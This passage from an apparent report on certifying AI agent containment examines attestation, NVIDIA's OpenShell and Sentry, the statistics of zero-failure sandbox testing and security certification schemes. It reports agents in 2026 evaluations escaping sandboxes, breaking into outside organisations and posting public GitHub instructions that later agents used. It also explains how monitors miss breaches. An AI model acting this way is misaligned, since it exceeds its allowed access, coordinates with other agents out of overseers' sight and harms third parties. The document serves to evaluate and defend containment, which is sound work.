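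A report usually describes how the machine started, and those start-up measurements don't change if an agent exploits a flaw ten hours later. The supplier can ask for new reports during the run, but a new signature over the old measurements would show only that the machine hasn't restarted with something else. Settings that an administrator changes after launch can also go unmeasured unless the runtime records each change in the register.

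A trusted execution environment also serves a different purpose from containment, because it protects what is inside it from the operator rather than protecting everything outside from the agent. A confidential virtual machine with an open network connection would stop the cloud provider from reading the agent's memory, but it would not stop the agent from sending customer records to a stranger. It might also make the agent harder to supervise, because the provider's staff can no longer look inside.

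Confidential computing can still help when several agents share hardware. Channel Post MEA's *Red Hat and NVIDIA Support a New Class of Autonomous Agents* covers a preview of confidential containers that the software company Red Hat built on NVIDIA's confidential computing. Red Hat aims to protect agents even if another agent has been compromised. That would support the part of a containment claim that says agents can't read each other's files, but not the part about the internet.

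In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat some trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD, and in some cases forge the evidence. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. NVIDIA, whose accelerators depend partly on the processor's protection, said that physical security around the servers could reduce the risk.

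An agent in a sandbox can't physically open a server, so these attacks do little to help it escape. They matter when the bank uses attestation to check on the people who own the machines. A supplier running agents in its own building has physical access and a commercial reason to present favourable evidence, so a certifier would want to inspect the premises as well as the signatures. In a large provider's data centre, the bank relies on guards and locks that the provider's SOC 2 report may well cover, so that report has some bearing on whether the bank can trust the chip's evidence.

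### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, has published a specification that uses these steps. Its Weight Custody Manifest lets a model's developer encrypt the weights, send them to a customer's machines and release the key only if those machines meet agreed conditions. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange. The protected workload asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. The processor, and the accelerator if the developer requires it, produce evidence that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and an encryption key for the reply. The broker checks that the certificates and signatures are valid and unrevoked and that the evidence is fresh, then seals the decryption key so that only that workload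 can open it. In the terms of RFC 9334, the broker is both verifier and relying party. Tying everything to one launch also addresses the problem of mismatched reports from different machines.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Those would be good signs that the design can move between chips and clouds, but they are the company's own results.

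Outsiders can run much less. The public demonstration puts the broker and the workload in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder for the key. The public test suite has 91 checks in four levels, all of which use invented certificate authorities, and it skips the cryptographic verification of accelerators. Pogorelec explains that a pass confirms that the code's logic works as written, and that confirming the hardware requires a separate test on the machine the developer plans to use. A buyer could easily mistake "passes all 91 conformance checks" for evidence about the chips.

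Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature cannot show whether it was made with an authorised key or one that an attacker extracted from the hardware. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

The specification protects weights, not the boundary around an agent, but the bank could use the same mechanism for the boundary. If the bank's service released the repository token only after checking the runtime's version and policy, a supplier that moved to provider B and forgot to install the right runtime would get no token. The agents would stop working, which is much better than having them work outside their boundary.

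### OpenShell and Sentry on other companies' hardware

NVIDIA's agent platform is the most ambitious attempt so far to keep the same containment boundary across clouds and chips. Half of it is fairly portable. OpenShell is open source under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and NVIDIA says that Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw can run inside it unmodified. A gateway evaluates agents' actions before they reach the host. OpenShell already runs on x86 and Arm processors, but Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* reports that NVIDIA claims minimal overhead only for its own Vera processors.

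Sentry is the half that cannot carry over, because it needs BlueField-4, an NVIDIA networking processor. In NVIDIA's largest design, BlueField-4 is on the server's only path to the model, so Sentry can watch and block an agent even if the agent has taken over the operating system. AWS's Nitro cards are built on a similar idea. A supplier moving from a BlueField server to an AWS one might therefore still have an independent card in the path, but with different rules and logs.

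In October 2026 NVIDIA announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, in which models run on its Vera Rubin systems, harnesses and OpenShell run on Vera processors, and Sentry runs on BlueField-4. NVIDIA says the architecture can run on Linux systems from Canonical, SUSE and Red Hat, on Microsoft Windows, and on the operating systems of AWS, Google Cloud and Azure. It is also working with Oracle, CoreWeave and other cloud companies on "OpenShell-ready infrastructure". It doesn't specify which of these clouds will offer Sentry. Even OpenShell will not enforce its rules the same way everywhere, because on Windows it uses Microsoft Execution Containers for isolation instead of the Linux kernel's features.

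According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, NVIDIA claims that Sentry quarantines and stops an agent "in milliseconds" if it tries to leave its software boundary. The company also claims that running Sentry on BlueField-4 raises the number of agents a system can support by up to 20 per cent. The announcement gives no test conditions for either figure. A laboratory would need to know whether the time is measured from when the agent acts or from when Sentry detects it. On a connection of 10 gigabits a second, about six megabytes can leave in five milliseconds, enough for thousands of customer records. NVIDIA also says that an integration with the software company ServiceNow can revoke an agent's access within seconds, but far more data could leave in that time.

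The same release describes the architecture as available now but says that many of the products and features in it "remain in various stages". A buyer would have to find out which parts it could install today.

On 10 November NVIDIA gave OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a non-profit within the Linux Foundation that hosts Kubernetes, the most widely used system for managing containers. Barkley (2026), in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, says that the organizations building OpenShell into their products will govern it. This weakens one objection to basing a standard on OpenShell, that a single chip maker controlled it. But these organizations sell products that depend on OpenShell, so they are not independent assessors of it.

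The foundation accepted OpenShell as a "Sandbox" project, a label that refers to the project's maturity, not to containing agents. CNCF (2026) defines such projects as experimental and not yet widely tested in production. Barkley reports that hundreds of organisations have used OpenShell and that it has received tens of thousands of contributions in under a year. Both descriptions can be accurate, since organisations can try a product without depending on it, but the adoption figures come only from NVIDIA.

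The foundation also has a programme that might one day make results comparable between clouds. LeMagIT's *KubeCON 2026* (2026) reported in the spring that the foundation would add requirements for isolating agents to its conformance rules for AI on Kubernetes during the year. The foundation's existing Kubernetes certification checks that a product supports the required programming interfaces, so that the same commands work on every provider's version. If the agent rules follow that model, a certificate would confirm that provider B accepts an instruction to isolate an agent, but not how well B's isolation contains the agent.

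The distinction matters because OpenShell, as Barkley describes it, lets customers connect their own computing platform, model provider, credential store and monitoring tools. This makes OpenShell portable, but two installations of the same version may have only OpenShell itself in common. NVIDIA and Google are working to connect OpenShell to Agent Substrate, a Google-led project that suspends idle agents and later resumes them from a shared pool of machines. An agent might then start a task on one machine and finish it on another. A report from the first machine would not cover the second, and a measurement taken when the software started would not cover anything the agent wrote to its environment before the pause.

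Some of the supplier's evidence still applies at provider B. A laboratory can test how OpenShell's gateway decides on requests under policy 17, and there is little reason to repeat those tests at B if attestation confirms the same version, policy and settings there. The hypervisor, the routes around the gateway, the machine's identity, the logs and any protection that depended on Sentry all need testing again. The company with three clouds and two kinds of processor therefore needs one set of tests for the gateway's decisions and six sets for the rest.

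## How much a test record can prove

The bank's first supplier reported 300 tests without a failure and claimed 95 per cent confidence that agents would break its limits in fewer than one run in a hundred. The bank can check that figure with a few lines of arithmetic and work out how many more tests a stronger claim would need.

### From clean runs to a breach rate

Let p be the chance that agents breach the boundary in a single run. If p is the same in every run and no run affects another, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, used the same model for software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

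The supplier wants an upper limit on p, so it looks for the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the limit is about 3/n. For 300 clean runs, the limit is about one in a hundred, as the supplier claimed. The 95 per cent measures the reliability of the method. If the true rate were one in a hundred, the supplier would still get 300 clean runs about one time in 20.

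The table applies the formula to stricter limits and shows what each would mean for an operator that makes a million runs a month.

| Upper limit on the breach rate | Clean runs needed | Expected breaches a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 |

The true breach rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the test record can't prove it. Even after three million clean runs, the operator couldn't rule out one breach a month. At 24 hours each, 300,000 runs add up to more than 800 years of running time. They would cost about $50 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

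The bank has far fewer runs. If its agents work around the clock in January, they will complete 31 runs of 24 hours. At a rate of one breach in a hundred runs, the chance of at least one breach during the month is 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27 per cent. The supplier wrote that its agents "cannot" cross the boundary, but its 300 tests don't rule out a chance that high.

The formula also assumes that the supplier chose the number of runs in advance and reports all of them. Suppose a sandbox fails on average once in a hundred runs, and whenever a series contains a failure, the supplier attempts a repair and starts a new series of 300 runs. Even if the repairs change nothing, the supplier has about a 40 per cent chance of getting a clean series within ten tries. The bank should therefore ask for the results of every series, including the abandoned ones.

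A repair that works also restarts the count of runs without a failure, because the earlier runs tested a different sandbox. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fix can introduce a new fault. They see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except by running the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

### Rates from the 2026 incidents

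Anthropic found three affected organisations in its review of 141,006 evaluation runs, or 2.1 per 100,000 runs. A rate based on only three cases is very uncertain. If the incidents were independent, their count would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected count would be 0.62 to 8.77. That is about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 runs.

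The rate depends on what counts as one event. Four of the six runs involved hit the same organisation, so counting each run separately doubles the rate to 4.3 per 100,000. If the runs count as one event because, as Irregular says, they share a single underlying issue, the rate falls to 0.7 per 100,000, with a range of about 0.02 to 4.

The incident rate depends even more on which runs the operator divides by. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were the ones where it thought a model could have reached the internet. Among runs in environments that were actually open, the rate must have been at least as high and was perhaps much higher. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, it included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as logs from training environments. The sandboxes had not become any safer, but the rate fell to four incidents in 481 million, which is less than one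 in 100 million and some 2,500 times lower than the first rate.

The UK institute's count looks far worse. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 4 to 15 per cent. That average doesn't describe any of the models well. GPT-5.6 Sol took its two unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs, or 3 per cent, while Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined, but the upper limit on their rate is still about 7 per cent because they had so few runs.

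Comparing the two rates to judge whose tests were more dangerous is meaningless, even though AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's. AISI ran one hard challenge with the internet deliberately open, while Anthropic reviewed a large and varied collection of evaluations, mostly meant to run offline. The models also differed. Most importantly, Anthropic counted organisations whose systems a model had entered, whereas AISI counted actions outside the scope of the test, including failed attempts. Pooling the results gives 13 events in 141,128 runs, or 9 per 100,000, a rate that fits neither set of tests.

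AISI's record can also be used to test the claim that agents can't reach the institute's internal network. None did in 122 runs, which puts the upper limit on the escape rate at about 2.5 per cent. But no agent tried to break out, so the figure describes how often agents escape when they aren't trying to, and is of little use for judging how strong the sandbox is. A laboratory testing the strength of a boundary has to count the runs in which agents attacked it.

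### When one breach leads to more

All these ranges assume that the events are independent, but in AISI's tests they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained activity, so the ten runs contain less information than ten separate failures would, and the range of 4 to 15 per cent is too narrow.

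A rare failure can become frequent if agents share what they find. Suppose agents find a way through a sandbox once in 100,000 runs. An operator making a million runs a month, or about 33,000 a day, can expect the first breach after about three days and, if breaches are independent, about ten in the month. But suppose the first agent to succeed leaves its method where others can find it, and the operator takes a day to notice and close the route. Up to 33,000 more runs could use it in that time. If the supplier wiped everything between runs but its customers didn't, its tests would probably miss this, even with 20 agents in each run.

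Runs can also be too similar to count as independent. If the supplier attacks one sandbox 300 times with the same model and prompt, the agents may try much the same routes each time. The standard statistical correction for grouped observations is to divide their number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within each group. If the 300 runs consist of 30 different attacks repeated ten times each, and ρ is 0.5, they count as about 55 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. Nobody knows the value of ρ for agents, and nobody can estimate it from a record with no failures.

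The breach rate also has to be stable. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. An agent in its twentieth hour has information about its sandbox that it lacked in the first, so a laboratory can't replace one 24-hour run with 24 one-hour runs. The rate may also change suddenly when the supplier replaces the model.

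Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program doing ordinary work would almost certainly never meet such a fault, but an agent looking for it might find it in an afternoon. Months of trouble-free coding are therefore poor evidence that containment would hold against an agent trying to escape.

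*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a similar point about tests of models. Success on a task proves that a model has at least that ability, but statistical predictions extend only to tasks drawn from the same set. SandboxEscapeBench is an example. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) found that capable models can exploit known classes of weakness. They built the benchmark only from such weaknesses, so a good result is little evidence about unknown ones.

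Other benchmarks with similar names measure different things. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), RedCode measures whether an agent will write or run code known to be risky, and SandboxEval checks a testing framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. A supplier that passed these benchmarks would still not have a breach rate for its own sandbox.

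### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Its average time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours, so a laboratory would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure if it ran one copy, and 114 years if it ran 10,000.

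Finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement does not give testers a practical shortcut. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after one repair to less than 0.1 per cent after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the reliability target after 23 repairs, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Each repair removes a fault that causes failures more often than those that remain, so progress slows as the program approaches the target. A long list of repaired containment escapes is therefore weak evidence that few remain.

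Another shortcut is to combine several imperfect protections and multiply their failure rates. A supplier might argue that its gateway and its hypervisor each stop all but one attack in a thousand, so only one in a million gets past both. As with laboratories that share a test environment, the multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

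With agents, the difficulty is that both layers face the same attacker. Suppose one run in a hundred has an unusually capable agent, which gets past each layer a tenth of the time, while other agents never do. Each layer then fails once in 1,000 runs, as the supplier measured. But both layers fail together once in 10,000 runs, 100 times as often as the supplier would calculate by multiplying the two failure rates. Two layers are still better than one, but the supplier has to test them together.

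Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives an input only once a month and a laboratory can test an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their billion-to-one target. Parts of a sandbox can also be tested quickly. A script sending a gateway 1,000 forbidden requests a second would send three million in 50 minutes, and if none got through, the laboratory could put the limit at one in a million for requests of that kind. It couldn't do this with whole agent runs, because a day of agent activity takes about a day to test.

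Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. On their model, the chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so there is an even chance that it will last as long again. The supplier's 300 clean days give the bank an even chance of another 300. For the 31 days of January, the chance of no breach is 300/331, or about 91 per cent. The 27 per cent calculated earlier was the worst case that the record couldn't exclude, while the 9 per cent left here averages over everything the bank might believe about the rate.

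The bank could reach a more reassuring figure if it had good reason to trust the sandbox before the tests began, but Littlewood and Strigini show that much of the result would then come from that trust. Someone who wants even odds that a system will survive a million hours, but tests it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in those odds from the start. If a supplier's n earlier products all met their requirement, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is only 92 per cent after ten successes, and it assumes the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good history with a long clean test helps, but not dramatically.

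In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether testers could trust the equipment and the "oracle", the part of a test that decides whether a run has failed. Anthropic's first search served as the oracle for its old runs, and Anthropic noticed the gap in it only in August, while assembling material for METR's review.

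They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below some fixed figure such as one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. They recommended stating every claim with the confidence behind it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

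Their most useful addition for containment is the probability of perfection, which is the probability that a control has no relevant fault at all. Good design practice is evidence for this, rather than for a particular low failure rate. If the bank is 95 per cent sure that no path exists from the sandbox to the repository token, the chance that an agent ever reads the token is at most 5 per cent, whether the agents run for a month or for ten years. With only a limit on the breach rate, the possible chance of a breach grows as the runs accumulate. But the 95 per cent has to come from examining the design, and it no longer holds if someone changes the design.

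### Measures other than the breach rate

A laboratory can instead report how much effort it takes to break a boundary. It hires specialists, gives them access inside the sandbox and records the hours or dollars they spend before they succeed. This helps compare sandboxes, because one that took a good team six weeks to break is probably stronger than one that the same team broke in a day. Marchand and colleagues used a version of this method to grade the difficulty of their tasks from 1 to 5, according to how long a professional experienced in container escapes would need. One expert assigned the grades, and two others graded independently and largely agreed.

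Those estimates were for weaknesses the experts already knew about. A team's failure to get in is harder to interpret. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, again, a team that has failed for 200 hours has an even chance of succeeding in the next 200 if nothing else is known. Human hours are also hard to convert into agent hours, since an operator can run hundreds of agents at once and they don't get bored.

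Time to detection is the time between the start of a breach and when someone responsible learns of it. AISI's was about three days. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its first three incidents, and about seven months to discover the one from January. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and had identified the first three incidents by the next day, so almost all of the delay in finding them came from not looking sooner.

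Detection times from real incidents tend to make an operator's monitoring look better than it is, because they leave out breaches nobody has discovered. They also depend on how conspicuous the agent was. If the agent in AISI's tests had used an ordinary connection instead of an anonymity network, it might have continued for longer. A laboratory would therefore have to stage several kinds of breach, including some that are hard to notice, and report the slowest detection time as well as the average.

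Time to stop is the time from the alert until the agents can no longer affect anything outside the sandbox. AISI terminated its runs within an hour, but the agents' accounts and files were still on GitHub, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the package was on a public registry, so its code could run on strangers' machines whether or not the agent was still active. A drill that times only how long it takes to shut down the sandbox would miss both of these outside effects.

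These times matter most to operators with many runs. If agents share a successful method, the operator with a million runs a month exposes about 100,000 runs to it during a three-day delay, but only about 1,400 if it notices and stops the agents within an hour. It could demonstrate that improvement in a week of drills, but would need roughly 70 times as many clean runs to demonstrate an equal improvement in the breach rate. An hour is still far too slow to stop a single theft of customer records, so a fast alarm can't replace a strong boundary.

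A laboratory can also plant faults. It might open a forbidden route that leads only to a harmless dummy server, without telling the people who attack or monitor the sandbox. If the attacking agents overlook the route, their failure to escape in other tests is weak evidence of containment. If they use it and the monitors don't report it, the supplier's count of zero breaches may be wrong.

The results can go straight into the zero-failure formula. If the monitors catch a share d of all breaches, the limit is 3/(nd) instead of 3/n, so a supplier whose monitors catch only half has to double its limit. If the monitors catch all 20 planted breaches, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that d is at least 0.86, and the supplier's limit after 300 clean runs rises from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Because both figures could be wrong, the combined confidence is only about 90 per cent.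 The calculation assumes that real breaches are as easy to notice as planted ones, but the people who plant faults choose kinds they already know, and in July OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody had known about.

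## How other fields certify safety and security

Makers of smart cards, aircraft and nuclear reactors also can't test for long enough to prove that a failure is very rare. Their regulators have settled on other evidence to supplement the tests, and on rules for when a certificate stops applying. Smart card certification is the closest to the bank's problem, because certifiers assume that someone is attacking the product.

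### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The developer writes a *security target* that specifies the product and its boundary, its security functions, the threats it counters and the assumptions made about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory checks these claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

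A developer could make this easy by choosing mild threats and generous assumptions. Governments and industry groups therefore write *protection profiles*, which set minimum claims for a class of products. NIAP's *Protection Profile for Retransmission Device* (2025), written for the US scheme, fixes the boundary and the lists of threats, assumptions and requirements for one kind of network equipment. When two products meet the same profile, their developers have made at least the same claims, which the bank couldn't get from its two suppliers.

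The seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how much evidence the laboratory examines. At EAL2 it works mainly from the product's interfaces, an outline of the design and its own tests. At EAL4 it also reads source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply a formal mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level means more confidence in the claim, even if the claim itself is weak. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 under a protection profile that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent. The profile required protection only against casual or accidental attempts to get past the controls, so the certificate, though sound, gave little assurance against a determined attacker.

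Where a security target does include attackers, the laboratory looks for ways to defeat the product and scores the difficulty of each, giving points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack needs. The table scores a hypothetical attack twice, using the standard's general point values.

| Factor | Human expert working alone | Layman with a very capable AI agent |
|---|---|---|
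| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents: 3 | Restricted documents: 3 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 13 | 3 |

A "basic" attacker can carry out attacks that score 9 or less. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19) and high (20 to 24). A product that only has to resist basic attackers would therefore pass despite the 13-point attack. If an AI agent could supply the expert's skill and do the work in a day, the score would drop to 3 and the unchanged product would fail.

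A certificate covers one version of a product in one evaluated configuration, normally for five years. A developer that changes the product sends the certification body an analysis of the impact. The body can extend the certificate to cover a minor change, but a major one needs a new evaluation, which may reuse earlier results. The certificate doesn't cover software running on an operating system or processor that the security target doesn't name.

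About 30 countries recognise each other's certificates under an arrangement they revised in 2014. Recognition can go up to EAL4 for products that meet a jointly written "collaborative" profile, but stops at EAL2 for everything else. If Germany certifies a product without such a profile at EAL5, most other members have to accept only the part of the evidence that EAL2 requires. One reason for these limits is that results at the higher levels depend heavily on the laboratory's skill at attacking products, which is hard to judge from abroad.

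European countries went further with smart cards because their laboratories had agreed on attack methods and how to score them. The European Union has had its own Common Criteria scheme since February 2025, with certificates that every member state recognises. Recognising a certificate doesn't oblige anyone to buy the product. The US scheme evaluates products only against profiles it has approved, so a foreign certificate based on another security target won't get a product onto the US list.

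### Composite evaluation of smart cards

A bank card may contain a chip from one company, an operating system from another and a payment application from a third. Retesting the chip for every new card would take too long, so evaluators build the certificate in layers.

1. A laboratory attacks the bare chip, for example by firing a laser at it or measuring its power consumption. The chip maker also writes guidance for programmers. It might tell them to check an important result twice, because a well-aimed laser pulse can make the chip skip an instruction.
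2. The laboratory writes a special report for the next evaluator. It describes the attacks it tried and the weaknesses that the software has to cover, without giving away all of the chip maker's secrets.
3. The operating system's evaluator checks that the programmers followed the guidance and that their security target relies only on functions the chip's certificate covers. The evaluator then attacks the chip and the operating system together.
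4. The application's evaluator does the same with the certified operating system underneath.

The chip report normally stays usable for about 18 months. After that, the chip needs a new assessment against newer attacks, even if its maker has changed nothing. If the operating system's developer moves to another certified chip, the combination needs a new composite evaluation because the new chip has different guidance and weaknesses. The evaluator can reuse much of the earlier work on the code.

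This partly solves the bank's transfer problem, since each layer's evidence comes with written conditions for relying on it. It also means a mistake in the bottom layer affects every product built on it.

### ROCA

In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found such a mistake in chips made by Infineon, a German company. They called their attack ROCA. RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature, depends on two secret prime numbers. Anyone may know their product, N, but working backwards from N to the primes should be hopeless. To generate primes quickly on a small chip, Infineon's software library built each one to a pattern:

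p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

Here M is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and only k and a vary from key to key. In a common 2,048-bit key, each prime is 1,024 bits long and should be close to random. But M is about 971 bits long, which leaves roughly 53 bits of choice in k, and the choice of a adds only about 255 more. Each prime therefore has about 300 bits of randomness instead of about a thousand.

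Three hundred bits are still far too many to guess. The researchers used a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith, which can recover a whole prime from about half of the information in it. They replaced M with one of its smaller factors, which still fixed enough of the prime for Coppersmith's method but left only billions of exponents to try. With only the public key, an attacker could break a 2,048-bit key in at most about 100 years on one processor core, or about a month on 1,200 cores, and in half that time on average.

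The affected devices were certified under Common Criteria at EAL5 and above, and some were also certified under FIPS 140-2, the US standard for cryptography. Ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal the flaw because the keys encrypted and decrypted correctly and the chip's random number generator was not at fault. To find it, an evaluator would have had to examine how the library constructed its primes and whether the pattern helped an attacker. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which certified Infineon's chips, routinely noted in its reports that it had not rated the strength of the cryptographic algorithms. Its certificates therefore did not rule out a weak method of generating keys, though most buyers probably assumed they did.

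The flaw then spread through composite evaluation, because the evaluators of operating systems and identity cards had relied on the chip's evaluation, as the rules allow. In November 2017, Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

The French security company NinjaLab found another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library in 2024. Someone with physical access to the device could recover a signing key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. NinjaLab reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Many of those evaluations covered the same code and relied on the same earlier work, so there were far fewer than 80 independent examinations.

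### FIPS 140-3 and its tested environments

FIPS 140-3 is narrower than most Common Criteria profiles. It covers cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and handles keys. The United States and Canada run the validation programme together. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, US federal agencies that need cryptography must use a validated module, and data encrypted by any other module counts as unprotected.

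Before the programme began in 1995, each government office had to assess encryption products for itself without standard requirements, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024). The bank is in roughly the same position today. The standard now has four security levels and 11 areas of requirements. Its test method breaks each requirement into assertions that must be true of the module. Each assertion comes with a list of the evidence the vendor must supply and instructions for what the tester must do with it, so two accredited laboratories should carry out much the same test. Government reviewers then check the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

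A certificate can be quite limited in scope. For example, the one NIST lists for the Go programming language's cryptographic module is at level 1, the lowest, and does not cover physical security. It applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside, and is valid until 12 November 2031.

The laboratory tests software in named operating environments, such as a particular operating system on a particular processor. The processor matters because many modules use special instructions to speed up encryption, so different chips can run different code. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026), any accelerating features used in new submissions must come from a list of known ones, organised by processor family and internal design. In August 2026, NIST added the features of Graviton4, a processor designed by AWS. By 20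 November, NIST had published four rounds of changes to its guidance that year, so the programme can keep up with new hardware without rewriting the standard.

A vendor can cover an untested platform in two ways. It can pay a laboratory to test the module there and submit the results, which adds the platform to the certificate. Or, if the software needs no changes, the vendor can affirm that the module works there. The programme permits this but makes no statement about whether the module operates correctly there or how strong its keys are. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) warns that such an installation is outside the tested configuration even if it meets the conditions for affirmation.

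Some vendors apparently blur the difference between tested and affirmed platforms. wolfSSL, which sells a validated module, criticises competitors for claiming that their code is "FIPS Validated" as long as it compiles without changes. It accepts that affirmation may be enough for some users, but thinks the practice could damage trust in the programme. wolfSSL has a commercial interest, but the distinction is sound because buyers using an affirmed platform have to rely on the vendor's word instead of a certifier's examination.

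The rules for hardware are stricter about what counts as the same product. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* describes equivalence categories, under which a vendor may list several similar devices on one certificate after running regression tests to check that the differences between them haven't broken anything.

### How long a FIPS certificate takes

A full certificate lasts five years, but a change to the module can require a new submission much sooner. The 2024 manual provides for 12 kinds of submission, including those for a full validation, a new operating environment, a new physical enclosure and a repair for a published vulnerability. Without the options that require less than a full validation, an agency may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

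The queue has been a persistent problem. Lawlor (2025), of the test laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff. The programme hoped to clear the queue by mid-2026. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) still listed 182 modules.

However, fewer modules were waiting for a reviewer to start. The list named 12 modules awaiting review, eight of which had reached that stage within the previous four weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025. The longest review under way had begun on 30 July. About 70 modules had moved on to the stage where laboratories and reviewers settle comments on the evidence, which can also take months.

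The list gives only the date each module entered its current stage, so total times have to come from individual cases. A Fortinet product tracked from May 2025 in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* waited 183 days for its review and spent at least 348 days in the queue. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that SafeLogic's module had entered the queue on 19 May 2026, and it was still in comment resolution six months later. Hurst reports that OpenSSL, one of the most widely used encryption libraries, received its certificate about 19 months after the software's release, including the time for the laboratory's work. A vendor should probably allow six months to a year after the laboratory finishes.

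NIST tried to shorten the queue by issuing interim certificates to modules submitted before 2024. NIST says these certificates last two years instead of five because its reviewers checked the submissions only for completeness. It also says the change greatly increased the rate of processing, but Lawlor told an OpenSSL conference that it hadn't significantly reduced waiting times. A buyer who checked only that a certificate was active would miss that an interim one involved much less review.

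On NIST's schedule, the remaining certificates under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), updated two days later, gives the same date. Agencies can keep using modules with these certificates in existing systems but not in new ones. The move did not make the modules any weaker. In more serious cases, NIST revokes a certificate, which ends permission to use the module altogether.

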